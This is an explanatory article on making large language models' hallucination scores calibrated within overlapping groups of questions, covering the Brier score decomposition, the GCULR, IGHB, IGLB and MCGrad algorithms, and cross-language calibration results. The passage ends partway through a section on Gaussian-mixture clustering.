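# Multicalibrated hallucination scores for large language models

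## What does it mean for a hallucination score to be calibrated, overall and within groups?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It answers questions fluently whether or not the answers are true. A fluent but false answer is commonly called a hallucination, and a hallucination score estimates the probability that a given answer is wrong. A chatbot operator might use this score to colour doubtful answers red or withhold some of them.

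A hallucination score is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match the observed error rates. If it puts the risk at 20% for each of a thousand answers, about two hundred of them should be wrong. Multicalibration also requires this match within each of many groups of questions. The groups may overlap, so one question can count both as medical and as written in Swahili. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to hallucination scores. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Most of the evidence on the method comes from these two papers.

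### What counts as a hallucination

Detommaso and colleagues assume a calibration set, a modest collection of questions and answers already labelled correct (Y = 1) or incorrect (Y = 0), and define a hallucination as any answer labelled 0. They don't specify what makes an answer good or bad, so human raters could label the answers by any criterion they like. A hallucination in this sense need not involve invention, such as citing a court case that never took place or a book nobody wrote, as the word suggests in everyday use.

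In most of the experiments, though, the labels come from the answer keys of public benchmarks. Several are multiple-choice tests, such as MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from dozens of subjects, and their labels record only whether an option is correct. TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, doesn't include wrong options, so Detommaso and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each question and labelled them by their word overlap with the key. Fedorova and colleagues took one answer per question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On their two short-answer benchmarks, they counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer or an accepted alias after they normalised the text.

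Labels made by matching answers to a key treat an arithmetic slip and a fabrication alike. They also count a lucky guess as correct, and a true answer as wrong if the key lacks its wording. A score fitted to these labels therefore estimates the chance that an answer fails the match, which is close to, but not the same as, the chance that it is false. The share of answers that pass, called the base rate, also varies widely between datasets. Qwen3-8B matched the key on 83.3% of its answers for MMLU and 21.1% for PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

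In the formulas below, x is a question together with its answer, and f(x) is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The hallucination risk is 1 − f(x).

### Three raw scores

A raw score is a confidence value taken from a model before any correction. Detommaso and colleagues use three, all from earlier literature.

For the True/False score, one puts the question and the proposed answer to a model in a fresh prompt, asks whether the answer is correct, and instructs the model to reply with True or False only. The score compares the probabilities s that the model computes for those two words as its next token:

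f(x) = s(True) / (s(True) + s(False))

If True has probability 0.60 and False 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8. The main results of both papers use this score. Fedorova and colleagues take the two probabilities from the 20 most probable tokens and treat the score as missing when neither word is among them.

Inverse perplexity needs no second prompt. It measures how probable the answer's own wording was. With t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the answer, and p(tᵢ) for the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the question and the tokens before it,

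f(x) = exp( (1/n) · [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)] )

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 give a score of about 0.74. Because the formula averages, a long answer does not score lower just for being long. However, a fact can be phrased in many ways, and a correct answer with unusual phrasing will score low.

The multiple-choice score applies where the options A₁ to A_K are given. It is the share of probability that falls on the favourite among them:

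f(x) = max over k of s(A_k) / (s(A₁) + … + s(A_K))

The benchmarks of Detommaso and colleagues come with several candidate answers per question, so they keep the candidate with the highest score and use that score as f(x). With four options, it can never fall below 0.25. They are thus mostly evaluating the model's pick from a list. They describe all three scores as heuristics with no guarantee of calibration.

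### Calibration and the Brier score

The ideal would be an f(x) equal to the true probability that this particular answer is correct. Detommaso and colleagues give two reasons for not asking that much. Once the question and the answer are fixed, the answer is simply right or wrong, so its "probability" may be 0 or 1 and nothing in between. And no one could learn such a function without seeing every possible question and answer. Calibration asks for something weaker, by pooling all the answers that receive the same score:

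P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, for every score p that occurs

The gap at score p is a(p) − p, where a(p) is the share of correct answers among those that score p. The average squared calibration error (ASCE) is the average of the squared gap over all answers, so common scores weigh more than rare ones. Many papers instead report the expected calibration error (ECE), which usually sorts answers into bins of similar scores and averages the absolute gap.

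The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950 for probability forecasts, is the mean of (Y − f(X))² over all answers, and it requires no pools or bins. A score of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.04 when the answer is correct and 0.64 when it is wrong.

A short calculation links the two measures. For an answer with score p, split the error into two parts:

Y − p = (Y − a(p)) + (a(p) − p)

Now square both sides and average over all answers with that score. The cross term vanishes, because Y averages to a(p) and so Y − a(p) averages to zero. Two squares remain. The average of (Y − a(p))² is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, a(p)(1 − a(p)), and the other square is the squared gap. Averaging over all scores gives

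Brier score = ASCE + average of a(p)(1 − a(p))

Relabelling the scores can remove the ASCE part of the Brier score. For example, if answers with score 0.9 are correct 70% of the time, their score can be changed to 0.7. The variance term shrinks only when the score gets better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score alone therefore doesn't measure calibration, because one model can have a lower Brier score than another and still be worse calibrated.

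Calibration alone is therefore easy to achieve. Assigning the base rate b to every answer gives an ASCE of zero and a Brier score of b(1 − b), but it doesn't help identify which answers to distrust. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a similar case. After a simple rescaling, the Jais model's confidence had a small calibration error but was close to the base rate for almost every question. A correct answer had between a 58% and 60% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one, compared with 50% by chance.

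### Two ordinary corrections

Ordinary calibration methods, such as histogram binning (HB), do not use groups. HB rounds every score to an evenly spaced grid, for example 0, 0.1, ..., 1, and then replaces each grid value with the share of correct answers observed there. On the data used for fitting, the resulting ASCE is exactly zero, and Detommaso and colleagues prove that the Brier score falls by the original calibration error, apart from a small rounding loss. On new data, calibration depends on how many labelled answers each bin had during fitting. A finer grid reduces the rounding loss but leaves fewer answers in each bin.

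Linear scaling (LS) fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

corrected score = expit( a + b · logit f(x) )

Here logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), and expit is its inverse, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The parameter a shifts all scores up or down, and b stretches or squeezes them. LS fits both by minimising the Brier score on the calibration set. It is hard to overfit because it has only two parameters, and it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged as long as b is positive. However, LS cannot fit a pattern of errors with several bends, so it does not guarantee calibration at every score. Temperature scaling, a similar method, divides the model's logits by one fitted number.

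The results of Fedorova and colleagues for Qwen3-8B illustrate the benefits and limits of such a correction. In the table, the Brier scores of the constant are calculated from the accuracies, while the two rows below were measured on held-out questions.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 83.3% | 75.4% | 62.0% | 21.1% |
| Brier score of a constant at that share | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
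| Brier score of the raw True/False score | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Brier score after histogram binning | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |

The raw score does worse than the constant on every benchmark. The four older models that Detommaso and colleagues tested did no better. Their average raw Brier score was above 0.25 on all six benchmarks, and answering "50%" every time gives 0.25. Binning corrects most of this, but on MMLU and MMLU-Pro the binned score beats the constant by only 0.002, which is within the stated uncertainty of ±0.004. Nearly all of the gain on those two benchmarks came from removing calibration error, and hardly any came from distinguishing between answers.

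### A score that is right overall and wrong in each half

Detommaso and colleagues motivate groups with the example of questions about US state capitals and questions about academic citations for theorems in functional analysis. Suppose, for illustration, that half the questions ask for capitals and half for citations, that the model gets 95% of the capitals and 65% of the citations right, and that every answer scores 0.8. Because 80% of all answers are correct, the score is calibrated overall. But it understates accuracy on capitals by 15 percentage points and overstates accuracy on citations by the same amount. Histogram binning would not change the score, because all the answers fall in one bin, where the score already matches the average accuracy.

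The Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. By group, the decomposition gives

- capitals: 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07
- citations: 0.15² + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.0225 + 0.2275 = 0.25

and the average of the two is 0.16 again. If one now sets the score to 0.95 for capitals and 0.65 for citations, the squared gaps disappear and the Brier score drops to (0.0475 + 0.2275) / 2 = 0.1375. The saving of 0.0225 had been sitting in the variance term. Seen from the whole population it looked like irreducible noise, and only the division into groups turned it into calibration error that a correction can remove.

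When two groups do not overlap, it is enough to fit a separate correction for each. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) points out that this method assumes disjoint groups. A question about state capitals may also be in Spanish and contain a typing error, and three separately fitted corrections would then give three different scores for one answer. Correcting each group once in turn is not enough either, because adjusting the scores for Spanish questions disturbs the calibration for questions about capitals. Multicalibration algorithms therefore correct the groups repeatedly until every group is close to calibrated.

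### Groups and multicalibration

Formally, a group is a function g, with g(x) = 1 if the question-answer pair x is in the group and g(x) = 0 if not. The function can use the question, the answer, the raw score or facts about the user. The only condition is that we can compute g(x) when the score is used, before anyone knows whether the answer is correct. The set of wrong answers is therefore not an allowed group.

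The mildest requirement one can place on groups is group-conditional unbiasedness, which the fairness literature calls multi-accuracy. The average score in each group must equal the share of correct answers in it:

E[ Y − f(X) | g(X) = 1 ] = 0, for every group g in the collection

The new scores of 0.95 and 0.65 satisfy this condition, but scores can satisfy it and still be inaccurate. For example, half the answers in a group could score 0.9 and half 0.5, while 70% of the answers at each score are correct. The mean score of 0.7 would match the group's accuracy, but each score would be off by 0.2.

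To catch this, one has to look at group and score level together. The group calibration error (gASCE) is the ASCE computed inside one group:

gASCE(f, g) = average of (a(p, g) − p)² over the answers in group g

where a(p, g) is the share of correct answers among those in g that score p. In the group just imagined, gASCE is 0.2² = 0.04. Its square root, here 20 points, is often easier to read. A score f is multicalibrated for a collection of groups, up to a tolerance α, if

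gASCE(f, g) < α / P(g), for every group g in the collection

with P(g) for the fraction of all answers that belong to g. Detommaso and colleagues and Fedorova and colleagues use the same definition, apart from a "less than" where the later paper has "at most".

Dividing by P(g) allows small groups a larger calibration error. Multiplying both sides by P(g) gives P(g) × gASCE(f, g) ≤ α. The product on the left is exactly the amount by which the overall Brier score would fall if one corrected every score level in that group, so multicalibration up to α means that correcting any single group would lower the overall Brier score by at most α. In the example, each half has a gASCE of 0.0225 and a weight of one half, so correcting either half would lower the Brier score by 0.01125. The original score therefore fails at a tolerance of 0.01 but passes at 0.02, even though it is off by 15 points for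 every answer.

Sampling noise is another reason to allow larger calibration errors in small groups. The expected squared error of an observed accuracy is inversely proportional to the number of labelled answers, so it is about ten times larger for a group that makes up a tenth of the data than for the whole dataset. Requiring equal precision in all groups would mean fitting noise in the small ones.

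The definition still allows large gaps, especially in small groups. At a tolerance of 0.001, the typical gap can be up to 4.5 points in a group with half of all answers, 10 points in a group with a tenth of them, and 32 points in a group with one in a hundred. For a group with one answer in a thousand, the limit on gASCE is 1, which rules out nothing. The definition therefore offers little to an operator who is mainly worried about a rare and dangerous kind of question, unless that kind of question is common in the calibration set or the tolerance is very small.

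### Where the idea comes from

Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced multicalibration, in *Multicalibration*, as a measure of fairness in machine learning. They wanted to address discrimination that enters during training, even when the training data are accurate. An earlier version, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), distinguishes data that already favour some populations from an analysis that adds, by accident or malice, a bias the data do not support. They proposed guaranteeing calibrated predictions for every subpopulation that some computation in a specified class can identify. That class can be rich enough to identify many overlapping subgroups of one protected group.

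The definition has changed slightly for language models. As Detommaso and colleagues note, the 2018 paper measures error by the largest gap, whereas gASCE averages squared gaps, which ties it to the Brier score but means that a large error at a rare score level can leave the average low if calibration is good elsewhere in the group. In practice, the data also differ. Earlier applications mostly used tables whose columns for attributes such as sex or race supplied the groups. Prompts have no such columns, so researchers have to construct the groups, either from clusters of text embeddings or from labels that a language model assigns, and a good part of the research on hallucination scores concerns how to do this.

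If a single group contains every input, multicalibration is ordinary calibration. Fedorova and colleagues observe that if every input has its own group, a multicalibrated score must be the Bayes optimal predictor, f(x) = E[Y | X = x], which has the lowest Brier score that any function of x can reach. This result requires exact multicalibration. With any fixed positive tolerance α, the bound α / P(g) becomes useless as P(g) shrinks towards zero, and in practice no calibration set contains the same input often enough to estimate accuracy on that input. Useful groups fall between these extremes and are large enough for reliable estimates, but different enough from one another to justify measuring them separately.

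### Do real models err differently on different kinds of input?

Calibration within groups matters because a model's scores are not off by the same amount everywhere, at least across subjects. If they were, ordinary calibration would be enough. Detommaso and colleagues computed the gASCE of the raw True/False score for sixteen broad MMLU topics, averaged over their models. It ranged from 0.024 in history to 0.178 in ethics, which correspond to typical gaps of roughly 15 and 42 percentage points.

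Researchers have studied calibration across languages more closely. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families with 7 to 14 billion parameters on human translations of MMLU, prompting each model in the language of the question. They measured confidence as the probability of the option the model selects, as in the multiple-choice score. The table gives the ECE in percent.

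| Model family | English | Average of the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.1 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 23.9 | 34.2 |
| Phi | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Olmo3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

Olmo3 was the only model whose calibration was no worse outside English, and it was already poorly calibrated in English. The direction of the error also differed between models. LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English and underconfident in the other languages taken together, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. A single correction fitted to LLaMA3's pooled data would have to raise scores in general, which would make its English scores too high. This is the same as the capitals-and-citations problem, with languages as the groups.

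Zhou and colleagues connect the size of the gap to training data. Qwen3, trained on text in 119 languages, has a smaller gap than its predecessor Qwen2.5, trained on text in 29. This suggests that broader language coverage helps, but Qwen3 was also trained on twice as much text. They also report that languages with more web pages tend to have better Brier scores under LLaMA3. This trend may partly reflect accuracy, since the decomposition shows that a Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Conversely, a model can have a fairly low calibration error in a language where it is rarely correct. In Yoruba, LLaMA3 has a modest ECE of 8.2%, but it answers only 27.4% of four-option questions correctly, barely above guessing, and its confidence is similarly low.

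*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (late 2026) finds the same tendency in a much weaker form. It covers 325 pairs of a model and a language other than English. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower than on the same items in English, while confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in 301 of the pairs, and the average shift was largest in Swahili, at 3.5 points. The study also tried the simplest group-wise correction, a separate temperature for each language, fitted on 500 labelled items. This reduced the ECE within languages from 4.1% to 2.9%. Jais fits the pattern in the medical study mentioned above, with a mean confidence near 0.61 in both Arabic and English but lower accuracy in Arabic. However, the Arabic and English questions were not translations of each other, so the Arabic ones may just have been harder.

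*Zuse* (2026) provides a counterexample in a family of models built for European languages. On the same questions in 26 languages, the gap between confidence and accuracy varied across languages about as much as sampling noise alone would produce. The gap varied a good deal across tasks. Calibration error within each source of questions averaged 0.035, more than twice the error for the pooled data, because pooling let overconfidence on some sources offset underconfidence on others. For these models, there would have been a lot to correct within groups defined by task and almost nothing within groups defined by language.

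## How is a raw score corrected so that it is calibrated in every group?

Correcting overlapping groups one after another fails because correcting one group also changes the scores of answers that belong to other groups. An invented example has 300 answers, all with a raw score of 0.5, and two groups: answers to questions in Spanish and answers to questions about capitals. The groups share 100 answers.

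| 100 answers each | Share correct | Raw score | After correcting Spanish | After then correcting capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, other topics | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Spanish, capitals | 70% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| English, capitals | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The Spanish answers have an accuracy of 60%, so their scores go up by 0.1. The answers about capitals then have an average score of 0.55 but an accuracy of 80%, so their scores go up by 0.25. But this also raises the average Spanish score to 0.725, which is 0.125 too high, whereas it was 0.1 too low before any correction.

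Alternating between the two groups would help here, since each further shift halves the remaining error. The algorithms below either solve for all groups at once or choose their corrections in an order that guarantees progress. They change only the scores, not the language model.

### GCULR: one regression with a term for each group

Group-conditional unbiased logistic regression (GCULR) gives every group g one adjustable number λ_g and adds it to the score of each member, on the logit scale:

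logit f̂(x) = logit f(x) + sum over groups of λ_g · g(x)

An answer that belongs to two groups receives both numbers. GCULR picks the λs that minimise the average log loss on the calibration set. For one answer, the log loss is

−[ Y log f̂(x) + (1 − Y) log(1 − f̂(x)) ]

If one differentiates this with respect to logit f̂(x), the terms simplify to f̂(x) − Y. A small increase in λ_g raises the logit by the same amount for members of g and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the derivative of the average loss with respect to λ_g is E[g(X)(f̂(X) − Y)]. At the minimum every such derivative is zero:

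E[ g(X) (Y − f̂(X)) ] = 0, for every group g

Dividing by P(g) turns this into group-conditional unbiasedness, which means that within each group the average score equals the share of correct answers. A single fit satisfies all the equations at once, however much the groups overlap. One exception is a group in which every answer is correct, where λ_g grows without limit and any penalty that keeps it finite leaves a small error.

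Detommaso and colleagues state the same result, but their proof has a gap. They differentiate as if the correction were added to the probability, which leaves a factor 1/(f̂(1 − f̂)) inside the average. The inequality they use to remove this factor can fail when a group contains errors in both directions. If the correction is instead added to the logit, as in ordinary logistic regression, the factor cancels and the result holds.

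In the example, GCULR sets λ to about −0.31 for Spanish and 1.55 for capitals. The three kinds of answers then score 0.42, 0.78 and 0.82. The Spanish scores average 0.60 and the capitals 0.80, as they should, but the score for each kind of answer is still off by about 8 points because two values of λ cannot fit three different accuracies. Adding a group for Spanish questions about capitals would fix this, but with many overlapping groups there are soon more possible intersections than labelled answers.

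GCULR also does not correct errors that depend on the score. In the earlier example of a group with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 but 70% accuracy at both, the average error is zero, so GCULR leaves the scores unchanged. Fitting a slope on the logit as well, as linear scaling does, would correct this case. It would not correct a pattern in which the error changes direction several times as the score increases.

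### IGHB: repeated patches

Iterative grouped histogram binning (IGHB) looks at group and score level together. It is a variant of the algorithm with which Hebert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration. As Detommaso and colleagues present it, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance α and round every score to the nearest multiple of 1/m, where m is 1/α rounded up.
2. Compute P(g) × gASCE for each group. If no group exceeds α, stop.
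3. Otherwise, for every group g and every grid score p, take the answers in g that score p. Multiply their share of all answers by (a(p, g) − p)², the squared gap between their accuracy and their score.
4. Find the combination with the largest product and give its answers the score a(p, g). This is a patch, and the product is its patch value.
5. Round the new score to the grid and go back to step 2.

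In the Spanish and capitals example with a tolerance of 0.002, the capitals start with the largest patch value, 0.06 against 0.007 for the Spanish group, because they make up two thirds of the answers and have a gap of 0.3. The first patch moves all capitals to 0.8. Among the Spanish answers, those about capitals now score 0.8 and the others 0.5, so IGHB can treat them separately. Spanish answers at 0.8 are correct only 70% of the time, so the second patch moves them to 0.7. Only the English capitals remain at 0.8, and the third patch moves them to 0.9. All scores are then right, although no group consists of Spanish capitals alone.

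Each patch lowers the Brier score on the fitting data. It removes the squared gap from the error of the selected answers and leaves only the variance term. All other answers keep their scores, so the overall Brier score drops by exactly the patch value, apart from rounding. A patch may worsen the calibration of another group, as the Spanish example showed, but the process cannot return to an earlier set of scores because the Brier score falls every time.

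The same reasoning limits the number of rounds. If a group fails the test in step 2, its patch values add up to more than α. The group has at most m + 1 score levels, so at least one patch value exceeds α/(m + 1), which is at least α²/2 for any tolerance α up to one half. Rounding then moves the new score by at most α/2, which raises the Brier score by at most α²/4. Each round therefore lowers the Brier score by more than α²/4 overall. Since the Brier score starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, IGHB stops after fewer than 4/α² rounds. For a tolerance of 0.002, this worst-case bound is a million rounds, but the example needed three.

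The guarantee on the final Brier score is also somewhat loose. After T rounds, the score is below the original score − (T − 1)α²/4 + α, where the last term allows for the initial rounding. At a tolerance of 0.1, this allowance is as large as many of the improvements one might hope for, so the guarantee that IGHB cannot hurt accuracy is meaningful only for small tolerances.

### Three points by hand

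Fedorova and colleagues use a tiny example to show what an extra group can do. It has three equally common inputs. The first always gets a correct answer and the other two never do, so the true probabilities are (1, 0, 0). The raw scores are (0.2, 0.9, 0.2), the tolerance is 0.2, and they leave out the rounding. The Brier score at the start is

(0.8² + 0.9² + 0.2²) / 3 = 0.497

One group contains points 1 and 3, and another contains only point 2. Points 1 and 3 both score 0.2 and half of them are correct, so their patch value is 2/3 × 0.3² = 0.06, well within the tolerance. Point 2 scores 0.9 and is never correct, which gives 1/3 × 0.9² = 0.27. This exceeds 0.2, so IGHB sets its score to 0, and the Brier score falls to

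(0.8² + 0² + 0.2²) / 3 = 0.227

Now both groups pass and the run ends at (0.2, 0, 0.2). Point 1 is always right and still has a score of 0.2.

Suppose we add a group that contains only point 1. Its patch value is 1/3 × 0.8² = 0.213, just above the tolerance. IGHB corrects point 2 as before, then makes a second patch that sets point 1 to 1. The scores are then (1, 0, 0.2), and the Brier score is 0.2² / 3 = 0.013.

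The new group helps because it separates answers whose errors had cancelled out. A stricter tolerance would not have had the same effect. With the original two groups and a tolerance below 0.06, IGHB would move points 1 and 3 to 0.5, their joint accuracy. The Brier score would be 0.167, and no further patch would be possible because the two points share a group and a score.

Extra groups can also make the result worse. In another example from Fedorova and colleagues, the true probabilities are (1, 0, 0.6), the raw scores are (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), and the tolerance is again 0.2. With a single group of points 1 and 2, IGHB corrects both and reaches a Brier score of 0.133. If a group containing all three points is added, the largest patch value belongs to points 1 and 3 together, and IGHB moves both to 0.8. This erases the difference between the raw scores of points 1 and 2. All three points now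 have the same score, every group is within the tolerance, and IGHB stops with a Brier score of 0.32. IGHB always chooses the patch with the largest immediate gain, which need not lead to the best final result.

### Why IGHB overfits

The guarantees so far apply to the data used for fitting. IGHB can do much worse on new questions, because very few labelled answers may share both a group and an exact score. If four answers score 0.6 and each has a 60% chance of being correct, all four will be correct 13% of the time. IGHB might then raise their scores to 1.0, and a later wrong answer that originally scored 0.6 would add a squared error of 1 instead of 0.36.

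Weighting by size does not prevent this. Suppose the calibration set has n answers, and k of them fall in a combination whose score a is already right. The expected squared gap from sampling noise is a(1 − a)/k. Multiplying by the share k/n gives an expected patch value of a(1 − a)/n, which is the same for five answers as for five hundred. With 40 groups and 21 score levels, IGHB compares up to 840 patch values in each round and picks the largest, which favours combinations where the sampling noise happens to be large.

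Iterative grouped linear binning (IGLB), which Detommaso and colleagues designed to reduce overfitting, makes three changes.

**Threshold sets.** IGLB replaces "Spanish answers that score exactly 0.8" with "Spanish answers that score at most 0.8" or "at least 0.8". It searches over groups, thresholds and both directions. These sets are larger, so their accuracy is easier to estimate and real errors are easier to distinguish from noise. For example, if a group's scores are 0.1 too high at twenty neighbouring levels, each with 1% of the data, one level has a patch value of 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. Noise alone produces about that much with 2,500 labelled answers at 50% accuracy. The twenty levels together have a patch value of 0.002, but the expected noise is still about 0.0001.

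For exact multicalibration, checking threshold sets works as well as checking single score levels. When scores lie on a grid, the answers at 0.8 are those at or below 0.8 minus those at or below the next lower score. If the errors sum to zero in both threshold sets, they also sum to zero at 0.8. With a positive tolerance, the two checks differ because opposite errors at neighbouring levels can partly cancel within a threshold set.

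**Linear patches on the logit scale.** IGLB fits linear scaling, expit(a + b · logit f), within each threshold set, because the set contains many different scores and adding the same amount to all of them would be crude. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 leaves the scores unchanged, so before rounding the best fit cannot be worse than the original scores on the fitting data. Detommaso and colleagues argue that the bound on the number of rounds still holds, but their argument does not directly cover patches on the logit scale, which they use to keep scores between 0 and 1. The argument relies on a linear patch being able to reproduce a constant shift. A patch that is linear in the probability itself can do this, but on the logit scale no choice of a and b adds exactly the same amount to several different scores.

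**Early stopping.** IGLB sets aside part of the calibration set for validation. It stops when a patch fails to lower the Brier score on the validation data, or when the set it selects for the next patch contains less than a chosen share of the data.

These stopping rules never check the tolerance. An IGLB run can therefore end while some group still has P(g) × gASCE above α, most likely a small group, whose errors hardly affect the overall validation score. IGLB also stops at the first patch that fails, even if another candidate would have helped. Its stopping rules therefore don't guarantee a multicalibrated model, although Detommaso and colleagues describe both IGHB and IGLB as producing one. An operator who needs a particular group to be calibrated has to measure that group's error on labelled answers that were not used in any part of the fit.

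### What the changes contributed

Detommaso and colleagues tested two of the changes separately. The table gives held-out Brier scores, averaged over four language models, with groups formed by clustering. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, MathQA contains math word problems, OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and BigBench is a mixed collection of tasks.

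| | BigBench | MMLU | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | MathQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGHB | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| IGHB with linear patches only | 0.252 | 0.260 | 0.258 | 0.342 | 0.200 | 0.224 |
| IGHB with threshold sets only | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.237 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.198 |
| IGLB | 0.242 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.197 |

Threshold sets account for nearly all of the improvement. On TruthfulQA they lower the Brier score from 0.305 to 0.204, and the full IGLB lowers it only slightly further, to 0.202. Linear patches without threshold sets worsen the results on five of the six benchmarks. Scores within a single level hardly vary, so the slope that a linear patch adds mostly fits noise. The study did not test early stopping alone, so the small difference between the last two rows could come from early stopping, linear patches or both.

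Histogram binning, which uses no groups, also scores 0.204 on TruthfulQA. On that benchmark, then, the changes mainly undo damage that IGHB had caused, and the table provides little evidence about the value of groups.

This damage does not always occur. Fedorova and colleagues ran both algorithms on answers from Qwen3-8B, again with clusters of questions as groups. On held-out data, IGHB and IGLB both had a Brier score of 0.127 on MMLU. Their respective scores were 0.163 and 0.161 on MMLU-Pro, 0.185 and 0.181 on TriviaQA, and 0.114 and 0.109 on PopQA. The largest calibration error in any cluster was lower with IGHB on two benchmarks and lower with IGLB on the other two. The IGHB runs included a validation procedure, which may have prevented most of the overfitting seen in 2024.

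GCULR and IGLB have about the same Brier score, but IGLB should have lower group calibration error, because GCULR corrects only the average in each group. In the tests of Detommaso and colleagues, IGLB did have the lower error in all sixteen MMLU topics, but the margin was modest. The unweighted mean error over the topics was 0.023 for IGLB and 0.027 for GCULR, and in most topics the difference was smaller than the variation between language models. GCULR is a reasonable choice for an operator with few labelled answers, since it needs one fit and has one parameter per group.

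### MCGrad: groups found by decision trees

All three algorithms need a list of groups, and the iterative ones search the whole list in every round. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm developed at Meta that needs no such list. MCGrad takes a table of features and uses decision trees to find the regions where the scores are miscalibrated. A tree splits the data by yes-or-no tests such as "age above 40", so each of its end points, or leaves, is a group.

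MCGrad also gives the trees the current score as a feature. A leaf can then stand for "over 40 and score above 0.7", which is a group combined with a score range, as in IGLB. In round t, MCGrad trains a set of trees h_t on the log loss and adds their output to the current logit F:

F_t(x) = θ_t · [ F_{t−1}(x) + h_t(x, f_{t−1}(x)) ]

The new score is f_t(x) = expit F_t(x). Boosted trees take deliberately small steps, and the fitted factor θ_t, usually slightly above 1, makes up for this. If the trees fit well, the condition from GCULR holds approximately, with trees in place of groups:

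E[ h(X, f_{t−1}(X)) · (Y − f_t(X)) ] = 0, for every tree h

This makes the new score f_t unbiased within ranges of the old score f_{t−1}, but multicalibration requires it to be unbiased within ranges of f_t itself. MCGrad therefore repeats the procedure with f_t as the feature. Once a round no longer changes the scores, f_t equals f_{t−1}, so the score is multicalibrated. In tests by Tax and colleagues, stopping after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of eleven datasets.

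To limit overfitting, MCGrad stops when the log loss on validation data no longer falls. If the first round doesn't reduce this loss, MCGrad returns the raw score. By default, each leaf must also contain at least 160 examples, and the sum of f(1 − f) over those examples must be at least 20. Reaching that sum takes 80 examples at a score of 0.5 but about 2,000 at 0.99, so MCGrad needs far more examples to adjust extreme scores.

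Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on eleven tabular datasets with 11,000 to 3.2 million rows, on tasks such as predicting income or loan default. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any of a large collection of groups. MCGrad reduced this measure by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for the 2018 algorithm of Hebert-Johnson and colleagues. On a short list of groups specified in advance, MCGrad reduced it by 54% and the older algorithm by 36%, even though only the older algorithm received the list. In live tests at Meta, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling, a close relative of linear scaling, on 24 of 27 models.

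None of these tests involved a language model's confidence in its answers. Tax and colleagues note that MCGrad could be applied to text through embeddings, but they did not try it. Labels that a language model assigns to questions could also serve as features. A small calibration set might be an obstacle. On the two smallest datasets, with 11,000 and 30,000 rows, MCGrad reduced the error by only 3% and 4%, though there was little evidence of miscalibration in them to begin with. With 2,000 labelled answers, the default minimum of 160 examples per leaf is 8% of the data, so MCGrad could not isolate a rarer kind of question.

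## How are groups formed from embedding clusters, and do they help?

Every algorithm in the previous section except MCGrad starts from a list of groups. One way to make this list is to sort questions by meaning. A text encoder, a neural network usually much smaller than a chatbot, converts each question into an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that act as coordinates. The encoder is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so a question about the boiling point of ethanol is placed near other chemistry questions even if they share few words. A clustering algorithm then finds regions where many questions lie close together, and each region becomes a group.

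Clustering question embeddings takes little compute, because each new question needs only one pass through the encoder, and nobody has to list the topics in advance. But the clusters are based on what the questions mean rather than on the model's errors. Detommaso and colleagues note that clusters improve a score only to the extent that they correlate with the probability of a wrong answer.

### Gaussian mixtures

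Both main studies use a Gaussian mixture, which treats the embeddings as if each came from one of K bell-shaped clouds. Cloud k has a centre, a spread and a share w_k of all questions. For a question with embedding z, the probability that it came from cloud k is

r_k(z) = w_k · N_k(z) / ( w₁ · N₁(z) + … + w_K · N_K(z) )

where N_k(z) is the density of cloud k at that point. Suppose there are three clouds, chemistry, medicine and history, with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A question about acid burns lies where their densities are 6, 4 and 0.2. The three products are 1.2, 1.2 and 0.1, so the probabilities are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. A method that puts each question in exactly one cluster would have to choose between chemistry and medicine by a hair's breadth, whereas the mixture keeps both.

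The usual fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It computes these probabilities for all questions, then re-estimates each cloud's centre, spread and share from the questions, weighted by the probabilities. The number of clouds has to come from elsewhere, and both studies choose it with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = d · log n − 2 · log L

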